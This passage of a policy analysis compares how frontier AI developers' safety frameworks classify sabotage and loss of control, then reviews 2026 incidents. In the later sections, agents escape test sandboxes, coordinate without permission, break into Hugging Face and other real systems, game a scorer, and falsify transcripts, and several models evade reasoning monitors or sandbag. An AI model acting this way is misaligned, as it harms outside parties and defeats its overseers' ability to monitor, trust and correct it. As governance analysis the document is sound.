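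A condition also directs effort to models that could do serious damage. A weak model that deceives its monitor is worth studying, but its developer may need weaker protections against it than against a model that can break into well-defended networks. Using weaker protections can save a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's newer monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the models it monitors.

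Perhaps the best argument for the modifier view is that the people who judge the biological safeguards must also ask whether the model could defeat them, and can't leave that question to a separate sabotage report.

OpenAI uses similar reasoning in its cybersecurity category. It warns that a model that can act autonomously and get past sandboxes (closed environments that limit what it can reach) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. This clearly describes a risk modifier, but if one ability could weaken every defence, a developer also has a reason to test for it early, before any other category reaches High. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, makes a similar point about OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the framework, arguing that a company should track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI does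 promise to develop tests and threat models for its Research Categories, but not to provide any particular level of protection.

### Only cybersecurity triggers misalignment safeguards

The three Tracked Categories have different requirements at the High capability threshold. All three require security controls. Biology and cybersecurity also require safeguards against misuse before external deployment. Only cybersecurity requires safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale internal deployment.

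AI Lab Watch considers this a serious weakness, although it welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the previous version covered in a single sentence. It would have liked the self-improvement threshold to trigger the same safeguards. That seems right, given where OpenAI sets the High threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches it when it is as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model in that role would be well placed to tamper with safety research, yet OpenAI's only specific requirement at that level is security controls. The company says that by then it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical, but it doesn't say how it would measure that progress.

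OpenAI's framework partly addresses this objection. The rule on long-range autonomy applies to all three categories, so a model that combined autonomy with High ability in biology or self-improvement should need a misalignment report too. OpenAI also says that its approach to Critical models must be robust to misalignment. AI Lab Watch knew of the autonomy rule but thought it too vague to rely on, because the response was only "potential" and OpenAI had not made clear whether or when it would measure the Research Categories. It also saw no connection between the category for undermining safeguards and the section on protecting against misaligned models.

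The commentary also objects to the evidence OpenAI would accept. A scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing, and good behaviour in tests would then prove little. OpenAI suggests one test that addresses this problem, in which testers train a deliberately hostile agent and check whether the monitors catch it. But because one well-supported claim can be enough, OpenAI could skip that test and rely on evidence that the model had behaved well so far.

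The unclear wording became a practical problem in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was at that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's main tests, which cover hacking challenges, weaknesses in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. Because OpenAI could not rule out High, it applied the cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

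The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group considered this a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company admitted that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and was relying on proxy tests, backed by its internal experts' judgement.

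The wording gives OpenAI only limited support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in OpenAI's explanation of the cybersecurity risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the organisation Encode, wrote on X that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

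Whatever the legal answer, OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also could not definitively measure autonomy, but it accepted proxy evidence that the model fell short. If safeguards apply only when two conditions are both met, a developer has to be cautious about both, because a mistaken "no" on either one removes the protection. Under a separate sabotage category, OpenAI would still have had to judge autonomy, but it would have had to publish an assessment even if it judged that the model lacked it.

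### The planned revision

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for misalignment whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training and testing.

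Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework. Its new monitoring rules already departed from the old conditions. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which a model used tools, provided the model was at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This requirement depended on general capability, while a further rule, which covered every other use of Astra with tools, still depended on the cybersecurity category. The two conditions may cover much the same models for now, since Sol itself was High for cybersecurity, but a future model that was highly capable in general and poor at hacking would meet only the general capability condition.

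OpenAI had a recent reason to distrust narrow triggers. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Any rule that depends on a capability finding can fail this way, including one based on general capability, though a lower and broader trigger leaves more margin for underestimating a model.

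OpenAI did not publish the revision before the first model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI released the model later that month and had not published version 3 by early December 2026. It has also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, but it says it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks.

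OpenAI's working practices have changed faster than its Preparedness Framework. In late September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning and described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. By November, it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. It also describes monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools.

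OpenAI says these newer requirements depend on a model's capabilities, access and stage of development, and apply whether or not a Tracked Category has reached High. The company has therefore moved some way internally towards treating misalignment as a risk to control in its own right, though its published framework still lists undermining safeguards as a Research Category.

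## Frameworks and laws that use both classifications

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's Gemini models, includes misalignment in one of its risk domains but defines that domain by its effect on other risks. OpenAI combines the two classifications differently in a separate framework that it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules.

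### Google's joint domain for AI research and misalignment

Google assesses four domains. Three concern misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The fourth, "ML R&D and Misalignment", covers both a model's ability to do machine-learning research and the danger that it will act against its developer's intentions. Google says the risk is that research abilities or "misaligned propensities" could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". It adds that the research abilities may be a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" for several routes to severe harm.

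This describes a risk modifier, yet Google also gives it thresholds and rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as a domain would have. Suppose a model can do advanced AI research. If thieves copied its weights, they could use it to build more powerful AI. If it were misaligned, it could tamper with the safety research it was helping to run. Even if neither happened, it might speed up AI progress so much that governments and safety researchers couldn't keep up. With a single domain, Google can set one threshold for the ability behind all three problems.

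*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives two reasons for considering misalignment alongside research ability. A model with that ability might act without direction, and developers are likely to build it into their process for making and deploying other AI. The second reason seems stronger, since a model that runs experiments and writes training code is well placed to interfere with both.

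Research ability is an imperfect guide to sabotage risk. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research but already met its sabotage threshold. A developer that worried about misalignment only in models capable of transforming AI research would have had no reason to examine this one. Google addresses this problem by setting a lower threshold that doesn't depend on research ability.

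### The threshold for stealth and situational awareness

Google's main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of the main foreseeable routes to severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe, though Google quantifies neither term. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, explains that the new levels also lead to risk assessment and safeguards, in proportion to the smaller harm.

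One of the tracked levels is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Situational awareness here means that a model can discover and use relevant details of the setting it is working in, and stealth means that it can get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". For a model to qualify, Google doesn't need to show that it would do this, or even that it definitely could.

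Google promises to assess the remaining risk from misalignment periodically once a model reaches the level. It may consider the model's inclinations, its abilities and Google's defences against it. It must also consider "high-risk internal deployments", in which Google's own employees use the model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. If the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers).

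Google can accept the risk if it judges either that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. It must also consider its security adequate. Under this wording, Google can approve a stealthy model mainly on evidence that it lacks those propensities. AI Lab Watch objected to OpenAI's framework on the grounds that a scheming model might misbehave too rarely for testers to see it, and the same objection can be made here.

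The rules differ between the levels in ways that matter for classification:

| Type of level | Scale of harm | Uses for which Google must accept the residual risk | Safety case required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, critical | Severe | External | Yes |
| AI research, critical | Severe | External and high-risk internal | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, tracked | Significant | External | No |
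| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Significant | External and high-risk internal | No |

A practical advantage of having a separate domain is that it covers internal use. Google doesn't require extra safeguards against misuse by its own staff, because it believes background checks and access restrictions are enough. If it treated stealth only as a factor that makes misuse more dangerous, it would have no clear reason under these rules to assess a misaligned model used only by its own engineers.

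The lack of a safety case is harder to defend. Google could find that a model might significantly undermine human control and still not have to make a safety case for it, unless the model also reached a critical level, such as one of the two for AI research. A model reaches the lower of these when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the higher when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The stealth level also has no "alert threshold", the early warning Google sets for its critical levels. Google's stated aim of telling governments about serious unmitigated risks covers only models at a critical level.

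These choices imply that misalignment can become severe only when a model is also very good at AI research. That may be true of tampering with a successor's training, but it fits some of Anthropic's other pathways poorly. For instance, a model could distort the information that reaches senior officials without being able to improve AI at all.

Google's assessment may also come too late. Google says it manages risk throughout a model's development, but its only firm deadline for fully assessing a new model's abilities is the first external deployment. Employees could therefore use an unreleased model for sensitive work before Google had established that the model was at the stealth level. Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 suggests that this period of internal use could be long.

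Google's framework develops sabotage as a separate risk domain much more than as a factor that raises other risks. When Google assesses safeguards against misuse, it may consider the chance that they will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", which a model could do. But Google has no rule that a finding of stealth must change its judgement about biological weapons or cyberattack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such a rule for models that can undermine safeguards. Google's framework uses the term "cross-cutting" mostly to justify having the separate domain and does little to connect that domain to the others.

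### How the rules on misalignment became firmer

Google first covered some of this risk in May 2024, under an "autonomy" domain in version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It removed that domain in version 2.0 (February 2025), explaining that a new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. This exploratory section concerned "deceptive alignment", which Google defined as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Google did not say how likely this was. It still classified AI research as a form of misuse, but noted that research abilities might eventually worsen the risks in other domains.

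Version 2.0 contained two levels of "instrumental reasoning". Level 1 had almost word for word the same definition as today's stealth level. A model reached Level 2 if Google could not detect or rule out a serious loss of human control even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. Google considered automated monitoring an effective safeguard at Level 1, but promised only further research for Level 2.

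That section was exploratory, but its standard of evidence was in one respect stricter than the current one. Google wrote that developers should make a safety case showing that the risk was low "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". A developer could do this by showing either that the model was below Level 1, and so incapable of causing much trouble, or that an automated monitor would catch it. In the second case, the monitor had to pass a control evaluation, in which a red team tries to defeat the safeguards. Evidence that the model was well-meaning would not have been enough for either argument.

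In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) moved AI research out of the misuse category and into its own section. It was the first version to call research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor". It also extended the safety case requirement to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research capability levels, and listed misalignment among the factors the safety case could consider.

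At the same time, Google weakened the separate levels for misalignment. It called them "illustrative only", gave them no criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable, and dropped the passage about safety cases for deceptive alignment. It now described monitoring as "one possible mitigation". A footnote excluded misalignment from the official list of risk domains because the approach was exploratory. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) likewise lists four domains and mentions misalignment separately as the subject of an exploratory approach.

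Version 3.1 therefore filled a gap by making Level 1 the stealth threshold and adding rules for accepting the risk. Google also changed "large-scale" internal deployment to "high-risk", which suits sabotage better because one model with access to security systems could do more damage than thousands of copies drafting emails.

However, Level 2 disappeared. Google says in the change log that it merged the exploratory misalignment domain into the combined one, but does not explain what happened to this level. A model that learned to evade monitoring of its reasoning would now cross no further threshold for misalignment unless it also reached one of the levels for AI research. Google would presumably consider such a change in its periodic assessments, but it no longer has a predefined threshold for the point at which its main named safeguard stops working.

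### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, a new frontier model. According to the report's executive summary, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds: the critical levels for cyberattack and for biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. This was a practical test of the mixed approach, because a developer whose model may be close to dangerous in biology and may also be able to evade oversight has to ask whether one concern affects the other.

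Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives "Loss of Control" its own chapter, equivalent to the framework's joint domain. The chapter first covers the thresholds, then assesses AI research, loss of control and the model's alignment more broadly, including whether the model cheats or goes beyond its instructions. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. So Argon, like Opus 4.6, raised concerns about oversight although it had not transformed AI research. Under version 3.0, Google would have had no binding threshold for those concerns.

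The report also treats sandbagging as a modifier. Google's chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has a section on whether the model recognised it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. The chapters on cyberattack and manipulation have no separate section on this, but both cover elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities), which may include some of the same checks. Google has gone further in practice than in its framework, which does not require such a section.

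thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a reason to, but then does worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection for now, because serious sabotage often requires difficult work, but the old Level 2 would have helped Google interpret findings like this.

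Google's only example of a safeguard at the stealth level is monitoring the model's written reasoning. This works only while the reasoning stays informative, and a developer that penalised what a model wrote there could teach it to omit its intentions. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi, Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors to preserve this safeguard. Thezvi believes such monitoring is getting harder anyway, for other reasons.

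Google's conclusions also depend heavily on judgement. thezvi writes that all the major laboratories increasingly run a variety of tests and then judge the results as a whole. In the blogger's view, this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely if those in charge only want to appear safe. The decisions so far have seemed reasonable to thezvi, but no company is willing to commit to anything. For its stealth level, for example, Google must decide whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" without having said in advance what that would mean.

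### Loss of control as a legal category

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, notes in *All Governances Papers* that the term "loss of control" appears in the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. But Apollo says policymakers have no shared, practical understanding of what the term covers.

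Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes a definition of loss of control that sorts events by how bad and how lasting they are. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than US agencies require to treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. A flaw that a model planted and engineers soon repaired would probably be a deviation, even if the model had intended something much worse.

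OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one large developer has interpreted the legal requirements. It is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document mentions no other frontier AI law, so it provides no evidence that New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 would require different categories.

To meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI assesses four categories of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its definition of loss of control includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI therefore treats loss of control as a separate risk, even if the model is not dangerous in biology or cyberattack.

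The legal framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, covering risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. The lower threshold makes loss of control easier to justify as a separate category, because an AI agent that stole on a large scale, or shut down a big company's systems while evading its operators, could plausibly cause a billion dollars of damage without coming near the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

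The framework also contains an element of the modifier view. OpenAI normally applies the framework to externally deployed models, but "in some cases" also applies it to internal use, for risks that result from a model circumventing oversight. Evading oversight is part of the definition of loss of control, but it can also bring a company's internal use of a model within the scope of the assessment. OpenAI doesn't restrict the extension to internal use to the loss of control category, so it would seem to apply even if a model escaped supervision inside the company and the main danger was a cyberattack.

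xAI, which makes Grok, divides the subject in another way. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company measures the model's behaviour in relation to two risks, malicious use and loss of control. It then assesses the model's abilities separately in the three areas of weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. Loss of control thus has a main heading of its own but no place among the dangerous capabilities. This arrangement separates how a model behaves from what it can do, so someone still has to combine the two to judge the risk of sabotage.

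### OpenAI's three tiers

Within loss of control, OpenAI sets three tiers that combine a model's ability to do complex work with its ability to escape detection.

| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of human experts | Has basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
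| 2 | Has about the same impact as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

OpenAI's examples show that the tiers correspond closely to sabotage. A model at Tier 1 might subtly underperform when someone tells it to. At Tier 2, it could leave flaws in software that expert reviewers would miss. At Tier 3, it could acquire resources and expand its capacity while people actively tried to stop it. Sandbagging is therefore a sign of the tier a model has reached, whereas the Preparedness Framework treats it as a reason to distrust the model's scores on other tests.

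OpenAI describes the tiers as "exploratory", except those for AI self-improvement, and says they may change substantially. Google also called its misalignment levels "exploratory" in version 3.0, but there the word meant that no rules for accepting risk applied. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as it does for weapons and cyberattack. It reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether to accept a risk, and will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high unless it adds enough safeguards. So the tiers already have some practical effect, although OpenAI assigns no specific safeguards to any of them.

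Each of OpenAI's tiers combines two abilities, which causes a difficulty similar to the one in Google's joint domain. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would classify a model that works as well as a human expert but hides its actions poorly, or one that hides them well but is unreliable on long projects. Google separates stealth from research ability, so a model can reach one threshold without the other. However, OpenAI explicitly covers evasion of reasoning monitors at Tier 2, while Google no longer covers it explicitly at any level.

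The EU rules have also led OpenAI to consider more than a model's capabilities. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report to regulators if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's own systems, materially increases the risk. Giving an existing model access to the company's training code might therefore require an update even without retraining. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its case might fail, much as Anthropic did in February for its judgement on sabotage.

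OpenAI now has two published frameworks that classify much the same behaviour differently. Under the Preparedness Framework, the ability to undermine safeguards matters mainly once a model has reached High in another category. Under the legal framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, that ability can raise a model's loss of control tier regardless of its other skills. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, but the legal framework is broader on this point. OpenAI doesn't say which should prevail if the two lead to different conclusions.

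This could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI has now designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under California's law. Sabotage has a clearer place in that framework than in the Preparedness Framework. But the tiers are exploratory and have no safeguards tied to them, so a critic would probably find it harder to show that OpenAI had broken a specific promise.

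## Whether sabotage causes harm of its own or only through other risks

Anthropic and OpenAI agree more about how sabotage causes harm than their different classifications of it suggest. OpenAI leaves undermining safeguards off its main list of risks, apparently because it causes no severe harm by itself. Anthropic gives sabotage its own category, but wrote in February that none of the eight sabotage pathways it describes directly causes mass casualties or comparable harm. It treats them as intermediate outcomes that create the conditions for a later catastrophe.

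### A category that Anthropic measures as a multiplier

Anthropic also sizes the risk by its effect on other risks. It prioritizes sabotage that could cause "a very large increase" in the likelihood of another catastrophe, and a footnote gives the example of a proportional increase of 50% or more. That would take a 2% risk to at least 3%. In a second footnote, Anthropic calculates that if models made a catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. The main text calls the potential impact "nearly as big", which overstates a half, though 50% is the bottom of Anthropic's range.

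Anthropic is the leading example of a developer with a separate category for sabotage, but it measures sabotage as a factor that raises other risks. This is consistent with the rest of its list, which doesn't require each category to have its own kind of harm. Both of its weapons categories, for example, can end in mass death from a chemical or biological attack, and they differ in how new the weapon is and how well resourced the attackers are. Anthropic also takes a particular interest in automated AI research because of an indirect harm, its "potential to produce a variety of further AI-related risks".

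Public health statisticians classify deaths by disease and also estimate how many deaths smoking causes. The smoking estimate is useful because persuading people to stop smoking is a different job from treating lung cancer, but statisticians don't add it to the count of lung cancer deaths. A developer can likewise define a risk domain such as sabotage by its cause, as long as it doesn't add the resulting estimate to its others as if sabotage were a new kind of harm.

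### What the multiplier adds

Let R be the total chance of catastrophe from the other risks if no sabotage occurs, q the chance of sabotage, and m the number by which sabotage multiplies R. The risk is R without sabotage and m × R with it. Averaging the two cases gives R + q × (m − 1) × R, so:

added risk = q × (m − 1) × R

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 2%, q is 10% and m is 1.5. Sabotage then adds 0.1 percentage points, bringing the total to 2.1%. But if sabotage does occur, the total rises to 3%.

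In practice, the multiplier would differ between risks. Tampering with safety research could make a later, more capable model much more dangerous, but it would barely help someone trying to make a known poison. The table splits the same 2% between two risks, with a multiplier of 1.6 for automated research and 1.2 for weapons.

| Risk | If no sabotage occurs | If sabotage occurs | Average, with a 10% chance of sabotage |
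|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.59% |
| Weapons | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.51% |
| Total | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.10% |

If the developer lists sabotage separately, its row shows 0.1%, which looks minor next to 1.5% and 0.5% for the other risks. If the 10% figure is right, this ranking is reasonable, since halving the weapons risk would do more good than eliminating sabotage. But a single figure doesn't show what the developer needs to do. A 10% chance of a 50% increase in the other risks adds 0.1 points, and so does a 1% chance of a sixfold increase. In the first case the developer should mainly try to make sabotage rarer, and in the second it also needs a plan for when sabotage sharply raises the other risks. It would be better to publish separate judgements of how likely sabotage is and how much it would raise the other risks.

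The sabotage figure can also change for reasons unrelated to sabotage. If a new model were much better at biology and R doubled, the sabotage figure would double too, even if the model had the same access and inclinations as the old one. The formula also treats q and R as independent, which they wouldn't be if weak oversight raised both.

It is also unclear which catastrophes to count. Anthropic's February verdict concerned catastrophes "substantially enabled by" a model's misaligned actions. In the example, there is a 0.3% chance that sabotage occurs and a catastrophe follows. Two-thirds of those catastrophes would have happened anyway, so sabotage is responsible for 0.1 percentage points. A developer that counted every catastrophe after an act of sabotage would report three times as much risk as one that counted only those that sabotage caused.

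A separate row also risks the double counting that OpenAI's approach avoids. The last column of the table already includes the effect of sabotage on each risk, so if the developer adds a sabotage row of 0.1%, it gets a total of 2.2% instead of the true 2.1%. The error grows with the chance of sabotage and the multiplier. With a 50% chance of sabotage and a multiplier of 3, the true total is 4% and the double-counted total is 6%. It is just as possible that nobody counts the overlap because each team leaves it to the other.

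A developer can avoid both errors by including sabotage in every estimate it affects and reporting sabotage's share as part of the total, as health statisticians do with smoking. Anthropic states its verdicts in words and doesn't add them up. But it relies on all of them together when it concludes that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", so a gap or an overlap between categories could still mislead it.

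### Harm that doesn't depend on the other risks

Under this formula, sabotage adds nothing if the other risks are zero. To allow for harm of its own, the formula needs another term:

added risk = q × (m − 1) × R + q × d

Here d is the chance that sabotage leads to a catastrophe directly, rather than through another risk on the developer's list. The formula ignores the small chance that both kinds of catastrophe happen. In the example, the two terms are equal when d is 1%. If d were 5%, direct harm would add 0.5 percentage points, five times as much as the multiplier.

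Sabotage would most obviously cause direct harm if a model copied itself to an outside server and operated alone. In February, Anthropic was fairly unconcerned about this, partly because it thought an escaped Opus 4.6 might well shut down from lack of money or technical errors. Part of the harm it described was indirect, since it would come from the misuse of stolen weights. An unauthorised copy running inside the company would matter mainly because it could help with other kinds of sabotage.

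Sabotage of government decisions may be a better example of sabotage that causes harm of its own. A model that skewed the advice reaching officials during a crisis could contribute to a war, and Anthropic has no risk category for war. But Anthropic considered this kind of sabotage unlikely for Opus 4.6.

The size of d also depends on which other risks the developer lists. Suppose an escaped model attacks a power grid. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, so the attack would belong to R, and the escape would be a factor that made it more likely. Anthropic has no cyberattack category, so the same attack would count as direct harm. Whether sabotage causes harm of its own therefore depends on the developer's list. A developer with a short list has a stronger reason to add a separate sabotage category, because more of the harm from a misbehaving model would otherwise fall outside every category.

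### The breach of Hugging Face

The incidents of summer 2026 provide some evidence on these questions because they show what harm from a model's own actions can look like. None came close to a catastrophe, so they can't supply values for the formula.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. An internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another without permission and about 700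 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way the developer did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. OpenAI also admits that it hadn't extended its usual safeguards to all internal tests.

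OpenAI (2026) initially said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they could already produce the answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Only part of this fits Anthropic's February definition of sabotage, which requires a model to have powerful access within the organisation it tampers with. The break-in at Hugging Face fits poorly because Hugging Face had not given the agents a role in its organisation. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fits better. The attempt to fool the scorer also fits better, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. But cheating raises a model's score, which would lead a developer that believed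 the score to add safeguards, whereas sandbagging lowers the score and might persuade the developer to leave them out.

More worrying, METR found that the agents extensively researched how to falsify the transcripts of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see, and that there was little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Even if OpenAI is right, a model that can falsify a record to fool a scorer might do the same to a safety monitor. Sabotage would then raise other risks, whatever the agent's original aim.

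OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July, but by late August it was calling it a "warning shot" about loss of control. The loss of control category in OpenAI's legal framework fits the breach best because it covers a model evading its developer's controls, although nothing OpenAI has reported suggests damage near the framework's $1 billion threshold. Classifying the breach under cybersecurity would capture the harm to Hugging Face but explain little about why the agents ignored their limits.

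The breach also shows a weakness in safeguards that depend on a capability finding. The agents escaped from the kind of test that OpenAI uses to make such findings, and safeguards that start after a test cannot protect the test itself. A separate category could require monitoring from the start, whatever the model's scores. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

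Monitoring would have helped only if someone had acted on what it found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On June 27, staff investigated a security alert, traced it to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A team responsible for sabotage might have seen evidence about the models' behaviour where others saw a network problem, but making sabotage a separate category would not have guaranteed that.

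### The intrusions in Anthropic's records

The three intrusions that Anthropic found in its own evaluation records also happened during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises had left the connection open (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

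The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a company's database and continued its attack after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model stopped after identifying that its target was not part of the exercise.

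In July, Anthropic thought these events were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both operational and alignment failures. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and identified two faults in the models, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

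This change of view matters because Anthropic's August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. Most of what happened was an honest mistake on the July account, and so fell outside the category, but counted as misaligned on the later one. When a category is defined by cause, the developer may therefore need months of investigation to decide whether an incident belongs in it. With a cyberattack category, Anthropic could have classified the break-ins as soon as it found them.

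Even on the later account, the incidents don't fit the February definition of sabotage. The models attacked outside organisations, not one that had given them powerful access. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It also isn't obvious how the intrusions would make a later catastrophe more likely. They look more like small-scale direct harm, caused by the kind of attack that Anthropic leaves off its list.

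Anthropic found that the misuse filters on its released model Claude Fable 5, which block harmful hacking, would have stopped the three main incidents. New monitors for sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A break-in looks much the same whether a criminal asked for it or a model chose it, so one filter can catch both. This is a good argument for handling a model's unprompted cyberattacks within a cyber category, but it doesn't extend to a model that quietly alters a safety experiment, which no hacking filter is designed to catch.

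### Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

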